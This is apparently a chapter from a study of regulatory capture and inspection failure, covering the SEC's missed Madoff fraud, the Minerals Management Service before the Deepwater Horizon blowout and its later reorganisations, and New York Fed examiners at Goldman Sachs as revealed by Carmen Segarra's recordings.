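In April 2004, examiners from the SEC's New York office found internal emails about Madoff during a routine visit to another investment firm. The firm had money with Madoff, and its employees had worked out that he must be misrepresenting his options trades. The exchanges did not handle enough options for his strategy, and it was inconceivable that he could find enough people to take the other side off the exchanges. The examiners understood this to raise "some suspicion as to whether Madoff is trading at all".

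The New York office then waited eight months, largely for an examiner who supposedly understood options. It wrote no plan and never contacted the firm whose employees had written the emails. One examiner later testified that he might have read "snippets" of them. Like the Washington team, the New York team looked mainly for front-running. According to testimony taken by the SEC Office of Inspector General, one New York examiner had joined the agency in November 2003 and worked on about three examinations in the first year. The team had no branch chief, the manager who would normally lead it, so the examiners worked on site without supervision much of the time.

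At first, the SEC's Washington and New York teams did not know about each other's examinations of Madoff. The Washington group routinely failed to enter its examinations in the SEC's tracking system, and had not entered this one. Until May 2005, only Madoff knew what both teams had asked him. That month, he told the New York examiners that Washington already had the information they were asking for. They contacted Washington, where nobody had heard of the New York examination.

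On 9 June the Washington team sent over its papers without a summary of its findings or open questions. The team had already noticed that Madoff's settlement dates did not follow the industry's standard three-day cycle, and that some of his options trades came before the share trades they were supposed to protect.

### Madoff and the examiners

The SEC Office of Inspector General describes how Madoff made himself the examiners' main contact in New York and controlled which of his employees they spoke to. He also tried to limit the documents they saw, and when they asked for more, he grew angry and suggested they should be looking for front-running. Other firms, including JPMorgan and the operator of the Upper Big Branch mine, have managed their inspectors in similar ways.

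Fox News' *Report Shows Investigators Botched Madoff Probes* notes that Madoff dropped the names of senior SEC officials. It quotes an examiner who found him "charming", "except when he was angry with us". The consultants thought trained fraud examiners would have seen his agitation and secrecy as warning signs.

Madoff first said he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". One examiner had begun to wonder who was on the other side of the options trades. Madoff told him he had stopped using options in January 2004. This contradicted the emails, but the examiner dropped the question. The team did not ask the feeder funds, although it had a list of them and several of Madoff's clients were registered with the SEC. The examiners believed they might face legal liability if they contacted the funds.

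Both teams also found that Madoff's little-known investment business earned far more than his famous market-making business, but none of the examiners treated this as a cause for concern.

The New York team made one outside enquiry. Madoff had said that Barclays cleared trades for his brokers in London, so in early May the office asked the bank for records of his trading. Barclays replied that he had recently opened an account with no recent transactions. An assistant director saw no need to follow this up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply. At a 2009 hearing, Senator Christopher Dodd cited the reply as an obvious missed clue, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010). The clue was a little less obvious than that, because Barclays had added that its British affiliate had a trading relationship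 with a Madoff company. An honest examiner could have thought the trades were there, but nobody asked the affiliate.

The New York examiners concluded that Madoff was not front-running, reasoning that he held his positions for too long and traded when the New York market was closed. Their conclusion was correct, but only because he was not trading at all.

### The Markopolos complaint

Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst in Boston, had sent the SEC complaints about Madoff in May 2000 and March 2001. In October 2005 he sent a longer one, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", with about 30 reasons for suspicion. He offered two explanations: front-running, which he called "unlikely", and a Ponzi scheme, which he called "highly likely". Since the examiners had just ruled out front-running, a Ponzi scheme should have looked more likely to them.

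The case went to a staff attorney in the New York enforcement office who had done few investigations and none involving a Ponzi scheme. She testified to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) that she had understood what Markopolos was alleging and knew that the examiners had not focused on it. But in an email released by the SEC Office of Inspector General (2005), the head of the New York examiners had written that the allegations were "basically some of the same issues we investigated". He also recalled similar allegations from the 1990s and advised Enforcement to talk to the examiners before going further. The attorney testified that she never learned of the 1992 investigation.

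The attorney's main reservation was that Markopolos had no inside knowledge and was essentially arguing that the returns were too good to be true. Her supervisor wrote of "some qualms" about a man who called himself an independent fraud analyst. Colleagues in Boston reported that he had very good sources but believed them too readily, and that some of his tips had led to good cases. Markopolos offered to come to New York, but the attorney did not think her supervisor had ever met him. When she asked about contacting the people named in his complaint, her supervisor said no.

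Markopolos gave the SEC his calculations and told it where to look. It was reasonable to think that an outsider's calculations would not prove a fraud in court, but the SEC could have obtained the records without relying on him. One of the attorney's superiors suggested early on that the team verify Madoff's transactions, and the idea remained on the team's agenda. The investigators had wondered whether Madoff was reporting false returns, but they put that worry aside when they learned that he sent clients a confirmation of each trade.

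### The testimony of May 2006

In May 2006 Madoff testified under oath without a lawyer. He later told Kotz, in a prison interview described by CBS News, that he had wanted the investigators to think he had nothing to hide. Just after the testimony, they asked for his account number at DTC, which they could have used to check his clients' supposed shares against the depository's own records. Madoff told Kotz he had thought "it was the end game, over". But nobody used the number to verify his trades.

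The SEC's files support Madoff on this point, although he was an unreliable witness and may have enjoyed making the agency look foolish. Kotz found that staff did not verify Madoff's trading with an independent third party in any of the five inquiries. The enforcement team asked the NASD whether he held any options on a particular date and learned that he held none, but took no further steps. It also drafted a letter seeking documents from the European firms on the other side of his supposed trades, but decided not to send it.

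The team spent most of its effort on two narrower questions: whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the feeder funds were telling their investors enough. He registered in 2006, but the SEC's adviser examiners, who would have known to check where the assets were, did not examine him after that. Madoff was "relieved" to get a letter saying the investigation was over, according to Truthout's *Ponzi Schemer Madoff Describes SEC Investigator as an Idiot*.

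More warnings followed. In December 2006 a self-described "concerned citizen" wrote that Madoff had mixed a late client's fortune of more than $10 billion with his own firm's funds. In March 2008 the same person told the SEC chairman's office that Madoff kept two sets of records, the more interesting one on a computer he always had with him. Markopolos made his last submission in April 2008, according to his timeline, published by Regulatory Compliance Watch. Madoff turned himself in that December, after the financial crisis led so many clients to withdraw money that he ran out of cash.

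When potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had examined his firm, and Kotz found that this encouraged more people to invest. Some private firms had looked at the same warning signs and decided not to do business with him, even though they had no legal power to demand records.

### Was this capture?

Eric Swanson, an assistant director in the Washington inspections office, was an obvious person to investigate because he later married Madoff's niece, Shana. Kotz's investigators requested all of his emails from his time at the SEC. Swanson testified that he had little to do with the Madoff examination after February 2004 and never discussed it with Shana. Kotz's office found no evidence that the relationship had influenced the examinations, that any other improper connection had influenced the staff's work, or that senior officials had interfered. Some of the SEC's email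 backups were missing or damaged, which limited the search, though the investigators hired specialists to recover the lost material.

The staff may still have deferred to Madoff because of who he was. He had sat on SEC advisory committees and knew officials socially. Senator Richard Shelby said at the hearing that Madoff had received "greater deference" than the people who reported him. This resembles the deference to status that Kwak described. The 1992 case also fits, since the staff were firm with Avellino & Bienes but left Madoff alone, even though he made the investment decisions.

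Madoff's fame does not fully explain why the SEC missed his fraud. The staff attorney on the Markopolos complaint testified that she had never heard of him before she got the case. His fame also does not explain why one office failed to log an examination, or why another kept a bank's reply from its own examiners. The examiners did not understand how Madoff's trades settled, and were looking for a different offence. A little-known broker who gave the same answers might well have avoided detection too.

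Deference probably made the examiners easier to satisfy, which counts as some cultural capture under Kwak's loose definition but not under Carpenter and Moss's stricter one. Madoff certainly meant to mislead the SEC, but he did it mainly by lying, which is evasion rather than capture. The 11 counts he pleaded guilty to in 2009 included giving the agency false documents and testimony, according to the SEC's *Post-Madoff Reforms* (2009). Capture by the industry is also an odd description of the case, because much of the best evidence against him came from people who worked in that industry.

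Madoff's evasion was not especially skilful, and SEC staff caught him in contradictions almost at once. It worked because they asked him to explain them. Incompetence therefore accounts for more of the failure than either deference or deceit. Lori Richards, who had run the inspections office, blamed a shortage of staff, writing that the SEC "does not conduct comprehensive examinations". Workload did matter, since the Washington team held back its letter to save time, but the agency had two teams working on the same firm even though it was stretched.

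The examiners only visited Madoff's firm, so the case is poor evidence about how years of daily contact affect an inspector. Rotating staff, a common remedy for overfamiliarity, would have achieved little, because most of the examiners were already new to the firm. Their problem was more that hardly anyone remembered the earlier inquiries. A resident examiner might have remembered them and noticed how often Madoff changed his story. But a resident who relied on Madoff's papers would also have missed the fraud, because the records that contradicted those papers were at other companies.

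### What the SEC changed

Kotz's consultants made 37 recommendations, and the inspections office agreed to all of them. Managers would have to explain why staff had not assessed a tip within 30 days, or had not begun a resulting examination within 60. Examiners would verify a sample of transactions with an independent third party and have direct access to the databases of organizations such as the NASD's successor. The consultants also wanted senior managers to say openly that they would support examiners who pursued evidence. This could have helped the New York team, which had feared being sued.

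Some changes had begun before the consultants reported. The SEC started training more than 300 examination staff as certified fraud examiners, drew up standard letters for confirming assets with the companies that held them, and set up an office to handle tips.

The SEC also tightened its rules for advisers who hold their clients' money. Under its 2009 proposal, an independent accountant would make a surprise visit to each of these advisers once a year to verify that the assets existed. The bank or broker holding the assets would send statements directly to clients. If the adviser or a related company held the assets, an accountant whose own work was regularly inspected by officials would also have to report on the controls. The SEC approved the surprise visits in December 2009. Its chairman, Mary Schapiro, said the safeguards were for cases where the adviser's control over the assets made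 fraud more likely, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Custody Rules Include Surprise Exams* (2009).

The final rules had exceptions. Advisers who could access client money only to deduct their fees did not need the surprise visit, as Snell & Wilmer's *Surprise! SEC Approves Amendments to the Custody Rule* (2010) explains, and pooled funds had an alternative to it. Business Law Today's *Congress and the SEC Should Enhance the Regulation of Investment Advisers* describes another exception, for advisers that operate independently of a related company holding the assets. The SEC also still allowed advisers to hold client assets themselves, the arrangement Madoff had exploited.

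These rules would not have covered Madoff for most of his career, because until 2006 he was registered only as a broker. In 2013 the SEC voted three to two to adopt rules for brokers. Brokers that hold client assets must now report every quarter how much they hold and where, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC's Aguilar*. They must also let examiners read their auditors' working papers and question the auditors, according to Day Pitney's *Preventing Another Madoff* (2013).

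Many of these safeguards rely on an accountant hired by the firm. Two of the complaints about Madoff questioned his auditor's independence, and neither examination team properly looked into it. A dishonest adviser could again find a compliant accountant, so it matters more that examiners check the assets themselves. In its priorities for 2014, the inspections office promised to keep doing so through "a risk-based asset verification process", while noting that advisers were still breaking the custody rule. Under a risk-based process, examiners choose which firms to check. Madoff's firm should have been near the top of any list of firms to check by 2005, but only if someone had collected all the complaints about him in one place.

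## The Minerals Management Service before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, 2010

On 20 April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was about to leave the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when oil and gas burst out of the well. The explosions that followed killed 11 people, and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days. A federal inspector had visited the rig 19 days before the blowout and reported no problems.

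He worked for the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department. Five weeks after the blowout, the department released a report on MMS inspectors in Louisiana who had accepted football tickets, shooting trips and lunches from oil companies. These gifts explain little about the blowout, because even an honest inspector had no duty to check most of the decisions that led to it.

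### One agency for revenue and safety

The Interior Department created MMS in 1982 to manage offshore oil and gas. MMS leased areas of seabed to companies, collected billions of dollars in royalties from them and inspected their rigs. After the spill, President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill to investigate. According to Morrison's *Blame to go around*, the commission concluded that MMS had a built-in incentive to promote drilling. Legal Planet's *Plenty of blame to go around* (2011) notes that the commission also blamed the companies, the wider oil industry, Congress and several administrations. Some of the pressure to drill therefore came from the government, which earned money from drilling, and that pressure was not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

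Drilling grew much faster than the inspection force. In 1985 the Gulf had 65 producing wells in water more than 1,000 feet deep, and by 2009 it had 602, but the number of inspectors had hardly changed. Lewis, Kendall and Suh (2010) counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, and five for 23 in the Pacific region, in an internal review after the spill, *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar*.

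MMS aimed to visit each drilling rig once a month and each production platform, which pumps oil from finished wells, once a year. The Associated Press' *Federal inspections on oil rig not as claimed* put the totals at 90 rigs and about 3,500 platforms. That works out at roughly 83 visits a year for each inspector, or one every three working days, on top of accident investigations and checks for three other agencies. Inspectors could reach the rigs only when the weather and the helicopter schedule allowed, and a trip to a distant deepwater rig was hard to combine with colleagues' visits to platforms near the shore.

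Companies usually knew that an inspector was coming. Coast Guard security rules required 24 hours' notice at some facilities. Under a 2007 directive, inspectors were to call the others 20 minutes before landing and again at five minutes, and some companies had special arrangements. In a survey by Lewis and colleagues, 90 percent of inspectors saw a critical need for more unannounced visits. Several also said operators stopped work in certain areas while inspectors were on board. Twenty minutes may be long enough to halt a risky job, though it is too short to repair a faulty valve.

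On board, inspectors worked from a checklist. They tested safety equipment and spent much of their time reading the company's records of its own tests, up to 34 reports on some production platforms. They watched drilling if it was under way, but were not required to observe it. In 2009 inspectors worked alone on about four in ten inspections, and might then need a company employee's help to observe a test.

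MMS gave its inspectors no formal training course, examination or certificate, although another Interior Department bureau put its onshore oil and gas inspectors through a programme lasting more than a year. New MMS inspectors learned from older ones, so the agency preferred to hire people who had already worked in the industry. Almost half of the inspectors surveyed thought their training was inadequate, and some relied on company staff to explain the equipment they were inspecting.

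Most of the inspectors interviewed also said that industry staff pressed them not to report violations, with remarks such as "there goes my bonus". One new inspector issued several citations on his first day on a platform, and the company complained about his "rude and unprofessional behavior" before he got back to the office. A company could ask the district manager to cancel a citation, and an inspector who disagreed had no effective way to appeal. Few citations cost a company much in fines. MMS issued 2,298 citations in 2009 but referred only 87 for possible penalties. It collected $919,000 that year, about what a single large facility might spend in a day.

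### The Lake Charles report

In October 2008 an anonymous letter to federal prosecutors alleged that MMS employees were accepting gifts from oil and gas companies. The writer suggested looking at the Island Operating Company, a contractor that ran platforms for their owners. The Interior Department's Office of Inspector General interviewed 15 inspectors and supervisors and read hundreds of emails, mainly from the MMS office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010), the office's report, presents its findings and some allegations it could not confirm.

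The evidence of gifts is strong because the inspectors admitted to them. One had attended 12 events at companies' expense, including golf, fishing and shooting competitions. Another had won two shotguns in prize drawings. Two inspectors flew to Atlanta on a private plane for the 2005 Peach Bowl, a college football game, as guests of an offshore contractor's manager. They gave different accounts of what they had paid towards the trip. All employees in the agency's Gulf region received ethics training each year, yet only one declared any gifts or paid travel between 2005 and 2009.

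It is harder to show that the gifts changed any inspection. The best evidence is an April 2006 email in which an inspector told an oil company employee that he took gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". He later denied ever trading leniency for a gift. If the email was accurate, he would have let his friends off without the gifts. The Lake Charles manager, Larry Williamson, told investigators that "we're all oil industry" and that some inspectors had known company staff since childhood. This is close to what Kwak meant by trusting members of one's own group, except that these friendships began long before the inspectors joined MMS.

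The investigators also documented a conflict of interest involving an inspector who had once worked for Island Operating. He joined MMS in July 2007 and was inspecting his old employer's platforms by October. Over the next eight months he made 47 such inspections, which produced 16 citations. On 12 June 2008 the company told him it would like to hire him, and within days he was asking about a salary of $65,000. He then inspected four more of its platforms, issued no citations, and resigned in August to take the job. Taking part in those inspections was a clear conflict, but the lack of citations is only weak evidence that he had become more lenient. At his earlier citation rate, he would have gone four inspections without a citation about one time in five.

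A confidential source alleged that some inspectors let platform staff fill in inspection forms in pencil, then wrote over the entries in ink. Investigators examined 556 files and found a small number with both pencil and ink, but they could not tell whether anyone had altered them fraudulently. A lead inspector said that MMS inspectors often used pencil themselves and routinely signed one another's names. If so, the files could not have shown whether the allegation was true, and they were also poor evidence of who had done each inspection.

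One inspector admitted using crystal methamphetamine and said he might have been under its influence at work the next day. A source's claim that he had used it offshore was hearsay. Federal prosecutors declined to take up any part of the case.

The report also included an earlier case with better evidence that an official did a company a favour in return for gifts. Don Howard, an MMS regional supervisor in New Orleans, accepted fishing and hunting trips and other gifts worth about $6,678 from Rowan, a drilling contractor. At Rowan's apparent request, he then improperly issued a letter ordering the company to salvage a sunken rig. The letter appeared to be central to a $90 million insurance claim. Howard's superior reported him, and MMS dismissed him in January 2007. He later pleaded guilty to failing to declare gifts and received a year's probation.

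His dismissal seems to have had more effect than years of ethics training. Several inspectors said the gifts stopped soon afterwards, and one recalled that "everything came to an end". Mary Kendall, the acting Inspector General, wrote in a covering memo that all the conduct in the report took place before 2007. That was broadly true of the gifts, but the job talks were in 2008. She was most concerned about how easily people moved between the industry and the agency.

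The Lake Charles affair was separate from an earlier scandal in MMS's royalty programme in Colorado. Employees there had accepted gifts from energy companies and had sexual relationships with some of the companies' representatives. These employees dealt with oil and gas that the government took in place of cash royalties, and they did not inspect rigs.

### The rig's inspection record

MMS's New Orleans district, not Lake Charles, was responsible for the Macondo well. But Strickler reported in *BP Rig Missed 16 Inspections Before Explosion* that Williamson and Marcus Mouton, a supervisor who had admitted going to company-sponsored shooting events, had both inspected the Deepwater Horizon in 2009. Investigators later looked for a link between ethical lapses at MMS and the blowout and found none.

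MMS first told the Associated Press that inspectors had visited the Deepwater Horizon 26 times since January 2005, then raised the figure to 48. Even 48 visits was 16 fewer than one a month. In the rig's first 40 months in the Gulf, inspectors had visited 40 times. The Los Angeles Times' *Oil rig missed inspections, records show* (2010) counted six visits in 2008, nine in 2009 and three in the first four months of 2010. Officials said that inspectors might skip a rig that was moving or in bad weather, but figures from an industry data firm showed that this one was working about 93 percent of the time.

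It was unclear whether monthly visits were compulsory. The newspaper described them as a federal regulation, while an MMS official called them a policy. When Lewis and colleagues asked to see the policy, nobody could produce it in writing.

Inspectors had issued only a handful of citations to the Deepwater Horizon since 2001. The most serious came in July 2002, when they shut the rig down because the crew had not carried out required pressure tests on parts of the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and blades on the seabed that can close a well in an emergency. After 2003 they issued only one more, for an electrical fault in 2007. MMS said it had withdrawn that citation on appeal, but the Los Angeles Times reported, based on agency documents, that BP had lost the appeal. In 2009 MMS praised the rig as a safety model for the industry.

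The last three visits, on 17 February, 3 March and 1 April 2010, each lasted two hours or less. Inspector Robert Neal made the first two. His son Eric, who had been training in drilling inspections for four months, made the April visit alone. He testified that inspectors wrote down test results only when a test failed, according to Courthouse News' *'It Was Kind of a Black Rain Coming Down on My Boat'*. The paperwork from a visit with no failed tests therefore contained little that anyone could check later.

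The April inspection missed at least two warning signs. On 8 March gas or oil had pushed into the well, which drillers call a kick, and the crew had taken about half an hour to notice. BP had to send MMS's engineers a revised drilling plan afterwards, but the inspection report did not mention the kick. The blowout preventer was also long overdue for a full inspection, which MMS's rules required every three to five years. The rig's senior staff knew it was overdue, and some of its main parts had last been certified in 2000. An inspector could have found this violation by asking for a document, but it was not on the checklist.

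Finding it could have halted work on the rig for a while, but would not have repaired the cement that later failed. The missed inspections also do not seem to be why the blowout preventer failed. The agency's own investigation, BOEMRE's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), found that the drill pipe had buckled to one side, where the blades could not cut fully through it.

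Days after the blowout, MMS inspected 30 other deepwater rigs and issued one citation and three warnings. *Deepwater Rigs Pass Inspections* (Van Ryan, 2010), written for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, presented these results as proof that the rigs were fit for duty. They were weak evidence because the Deepwater Horizon had also passed inspection.

### Could an honest inspector have prevented the blowout?

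By 20 April the crew had finished drilling and was sealing the well so that another rig could reopen it later. Heavy drilling mud had been holding back the oil and gas. The crew planned to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is lighter, so the cement at the bottom would have to hold back the oil and gas on its own. To check the cement, they ran a negative pressure test, in which they lowered the pressure inside the well and watched for flow or rising pressure.

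Pressure in the drill pipe stayed high during the test, which was a clear warning because it should have matched the pressure in a second line, from which nothing was flowing. The crew attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", an explanation BOEMRE later called unfounded. They watched the second line for half an hour and decided at about 7:45 pm that the cement was sound. Oil and gas then rose through the well for some time before anyone noticed at 9:42 pm, and the first explosion followed within minutes.

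MMS's rules did not require a negative pressure test. Requiring one would not have helped by itself, because the crew did the test, as BP had told MMS it would, but misread the result. As the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) points out, no regulator had to review the result before work continued. A reviewer might have seen that the cement had failed.

The rules also did not cover much of what had weakened the well, so inspectors could not cite a company for it. For example, the rules did not require BP to report laboratory tests of its cement, and they set no minimum number of barriers between the oil and the rig. In *Criticizing the Inspectors*, Michael Bromwich, who took over the agency after the spill, argued that it was unfair to blame inspectors for not understanding cementing, because the agency's drilling engineers were responsible for reviewing it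 (Bromwich, 2010). He added that the rules did not require inspectors to observe drilling routinely and that the agency could not afford to have them do so.

MMS's engineers had not done much better than its inspectors. The New Orleans office had one engineer assigned to drilling permits, who reviewed several hundred applications a year. The rules required a company to show that its blowout preventer could cut the drill pipe, but the engineer who approved BP's permit testified that he had never looked for this evidence. In mid-April MMS also approved three versions of BP's plans for the well's final section of pipe, all with obvious errors.

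MMS engineers had their best chance to intervene on 16 April, when BP asked to set the final cement plug about 3,000 feet below the seabed, although the rules normally allowed no more than 1,000. The change meant removing far more mud before the plug was in place, which put more strain on the cement at the bottom of the well. MMS could have refused under its existing rules without visiting the rig. One of BP's own engineers had doubted that MMS would agree, but it approved the request in less than 90 minutes. The official responsible later admitted that he had no training in the equipment that BP had given as its reason for the change.

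In a few cases MMS staff recognised risks in the well's design but said nothing. They explained that their job was to check plans against the regulations, not to give advice, and one feared that people would blame him if his suggestion went wrong. This failure differed from the one at Davis-Besse, where the resident inspectors had not understood what the rust meant.

An incorruptible inspector making the usual monthly visit would therefore almost certainly not have prevented the blowout. A permanent inspector on the rig might have, but only one who understood the test, was watching at the right moment and could order the crew to stop. Experienced people on board had talked themselves into accepting the result, and they might have persuaded even that inspector. It would have been more reliable to require the crew to send the readings to a qualified engineer on shore and wait for approval.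 The National Commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, the cement supplier Halliburton and the rig owner Transocean, and warned that government oversight alone could not make drilling safe.

### Splitting the agency, and putting it back together

On 19 May 2010 the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered MMS to be split into three bodies. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over royalty collection that year. The rest of MMS operated under a new name until October 2011, when it split into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which handled inspections. The aim was partly to separate the people who policed drilling from those who collected money from it.

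The National Commission called the reorganisation a "significant improvement" but thought deeper problems remained, according to Morrison. It wanted further changes to protect the regulator from political pressure and give it more technical expertise. Seven months after the blowout, the Wall Street Journal found inspectors still working with checklists and pencils, and managers still undermining them. In 2016 GAO reported that the safety bureau's later restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. New regulations made a more direct difference by requiring negative pressure tests and making companies submit their test procedures in advance and keep the results for inspection.

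Only part of the separation still stands. On 10 July 2026 the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, signed an order that merged leasing and safety into a new Marine Minerals Administration and left revenue collection independent. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* keeps the safety regulations adopted since 2010 in force. It justifies the merger partly on the ground that reviews had traced the disaster mainly to company failures rather than to how MMS was organised. This reading is selective, because the National Commission blamed the companies for the immediate causes but also called for fundamental reform of the regulator's structure.

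The department expects the merger to remove duplicated management and make better use of its experts. It also wants faster permits, Newsday reported when officials announced the plan in April. That goal is questionable given the 90-minute approval at Macondo, unless the new agency also has more engineers to review applications. The administration has instead proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 percent, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. Democrats and environmental groups say the merger reverses a key reform (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The new agency's director has until April 2027 to settle its structure, including who will have authority over safety enforcement.

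## New York Fed examiners at Goldman Sachs, and the recordings published in 2014

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's examiners at the investment bank Goldman Sachs were much better placed than the inspectors who flew out to the Deepwater Horizon, who stayed for two hours or less and had little training. The examiners had their own floor in Goldman's offices and a legal right to any document they asked for, and from 2011 they included specialists with years of industry experience. One of these specialists, a lawyer named Carmen Segarra, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the New York Fed fired her in May 2012.

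In September 2014 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings. Regulators' discussions about individual banks are confidential, so outsiders rarely hear what happens to an examiner's finding before officials decide what to do about it. In the recordings, the examiners mostly have the evidence they need, and argue about how strongly to state it and whether they can act on it.

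### The Beim report

In the spring of 2009 William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim to find out why the New York Fed had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, had eight senior officials to help him and could ask anyone anything, on condition that the results stayed secret. He later told senators that his report was largely in the words of those officials and their witnesses, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2015).

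Beim's 27-page report described the New York Fed as too deferential to banks and to its own hierarchy. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and their findings grew weaker as reviewers at each level sought consensus. One supervisor had told Beim's team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused. Beim also found that staff had noticed risks growing before the crisis and had given long presentations about them, but nobody ended those meetings by proposing what to do next.

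Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire independent thinkers, even at the risk of hiring "disruptive personalities", and grade employees on their willingness to contradict their managers. He gave the report to Dudley and heard nothing more about it. The commission investigating the financial crisis released it in 2011 among hundreds of other documents, and almost nobody noticed it.

The New York Fed reorganised its bank supervision that year. Previously, generalists known as relationship managers had worked inside each bank and called in specialists for in-depth reviews. Some specialists had complained to Beim that the relationship managers acted as gatekeepers. Under the new system, the specialists also worked inside the banks and could examine their own subjects continuously. Each had a manager in their own field but was also expected to answer to the senior New York Fed official at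 the bank.

This gave the specialists better access to the banks, but it did not settle who had the final say. In January 2012, legal and compliance specialists from several banks met and complained about this problem. ProPublica reports that Sarah Dahlgren, the New York Fed's head of supervision, stopped by the meeting and acknowledged that the problem existed at JPMorgan. Segarra's personality therefore does not fully explain the quarrels at Goldman.

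### Segarra's assignment

Segarra joined on 31 October 2011 after more than 13 years in compliance, the work of making sure a bank follows the rules. She had worked at Citigroup and Société Générale but had never been an examiner. Michael Silva, the senior New York Fed official at Goldman, had never been one either. He was a lawyer who had been at the New York Fed for about 20 years, had served as chief of staff to Dudley's predecessor, and was one of the eight officials who had helped Beim. Segarra's direct manager was Johnathon Kim, who supervised the legal and compliance specialists.

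Kim asked her to examine how Goldman handled conflicts of interest, along with several deals that had attracted regulators' attention. She judged the bank against SR 08-08, a 2008 letter in which the Federal Reserve told large banks to manage compliance risks across the whole firm. According to ProPublica, conflicts at Goldman mattered because the SEC had fined the bank $550 million over a mortgage deal, and because Goldman was advising El Paso, an energy company, on its sale to Kinder Morgan, in which Goldman owned a $4 billion stake.

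Examiners spent months pressing Goldman for details of the El Paso deal, then learned from news reports that the lead Goldman banker advising El Paso had $340,000 of his own money in Kinder Morgan. The examiners worked inside the bank and had a legal right to its documents, but they had not found this stake, which came out through a shareholders' lawsuit.

### The Santander deal

At 3:54 pm on Friday 6 January 2012, Goldman emailed its examiners about a deal with Banco Santander, a large Spanish bank. European regulators were requiring banks to hold more capital, which absorbs losses. Santander would transfer some of its shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would hold them for a few years and then return them. The deal reduced the capital Santander needed and let it announce that it had met the new requirement six months early. One of Silva's colleagues compared the arrangement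 to "getting paid to watch a briefcase". Silva put Goldman's fee at $40 million and thought Goldman might earn far more by trading the shares.

The deal closed that Sunday. Silva thought it was legal, but told his team that it was "window dressing" to make Santander look healthier than it was. When he asked Goldman's executives why they should do the deal, they explained why it was allowed. Shortly before a meeting with Goldman about the deal, he told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in", because the lawyer did not want the Fed claiming powers it did not have.

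Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to tell the New York Fed about the deal and obtain its "no objection", which Silva had never given. Before the meeting, Silva called the deal "legal but shady" and said he wanted to keep the bankers nervous. But when he raised the clause, a Goldman executive said it was there for Goldman's benefit and did not oblige the bank to seek approval, and the examiners moved on.

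When the Fed team returned to its own floor, one of its lawyers praised Goldman's thoroughness. An examiner worried that hard questioning would discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future, and suggested reassuring it that their "inquisitiveness" was not necessarily criticism. His concern had some basis, because Goldman had volunteered the information. But Goldman was legally required to answer the Fed's questions, so the examiners needed its goodwill less than he supposed. Beim attributed some behaviour of this kind to wanting to stay on good terms with people one sees every day, which is also one of Kwak's three channels of cultural capture.

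Later that month the team discussed sending Goldman a letter of concern that would not require it to do anything. Segarra suggested that Goldman might have skipped the background checks that the Fed's money-laundering guidance called for, which could have given the team grounds for stronger action. Nobody pursued this. The recordings do not make clear whether the team sent the letter. Silva was satisfied that he had "fussed at 'em pretty good" and that Goldman would think twice next time.

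Dudley gave the Senate a fuller account in November 2014. According to the Senate Banking Committee, he said that the Fed's lawyers had judged the deal legal, that the companies had disclosed it publicly, and that the Bank of Spain had no objection. The New York Fed had also made Goldman tell Santander that the Fed had never approved the deal, and show that Goldman had not implied Fed approval in any other transaction. Segarra's clause had therefore prompted the New York Fed to act, although a listener to the published excerpts would think the matter ended with Goldman's explanation.

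Under questioning from Senator Elizabeth Warren, Dudley agreed that a legal transaction could still endanger a bank, and that regulators could then have reason to stop it. He said the supervisors had concluded that this deal did not endanger Goldman, which is believable for a publicly disclosed transaction of this size. But the deal could mislead people who relied on Santander's capital figures. Warren asked whether anyone had warned the European Banking Authority, which had set the capital requirement, and Dudley did not know. A warning would have taken the New York Fed very little effort and would not have required any power over the deal.

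### The conflicts policy

The dispute over Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy went further because it was about Segarra's own finding. She had to decide whether Goldman had a comprehensive, firm-wide policy on 1 November 2011. According to her minutes of an early meeting, an executive said there was "no one policy per se". On 8 December, the head of the group that managed conflicts and helped select the bank's business said she did not regard the group's work as a legal and compliance function.

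According to Segarra's notes, Silva called the examiners together after that meeting. He was worried that Goldman was managing its conflicts badly, and that if clients found out how badly, they might leave and cause serious financial damage. A business-line specialist, as the former relationship managers were now called, later asked to change Segarra's minutes of the meeting. Her fellow compliance specialists told her nobody should alter them, because they were evidence for her examination.

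Segarra asked Goldman twice for each division's policies and received them in March 2012. According to their documents, two divisions' first policies dated from December 2011, after the date she was examining. Another division's documents were incomplete. On 21 March she presented her conclusion to the specialists from other large banks. She and another examiner present say the group agreed with her, and a summary sheet recommended lowering Goldman's rating for policies and procedures from "satisfactory" to "fair". Segarra says she showed her findings to Silva and his deputy, Michael Koh, a week later and neither objected. At a meeting in April she asked the executive in charge of conflicts whether the bank had a definition of a conflict of interest, and was told that it did not.

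In May, while Segarra was off sick, Silva told colleagues he was thinking of telling Goldman that it had no policy. A business-line specialist replied that there was one on the bank's website. The policy was a section of Goldman's code of conduct, and Silva thought it defined conflicts, prohibited them and told employees what to do about them. He wrote to Segarra that her repeated statements that Goldman had no policy at all were "debatable at best, or alternatively, plainly incorrect". Kim accused her of trying to "front-run the supervisory process".

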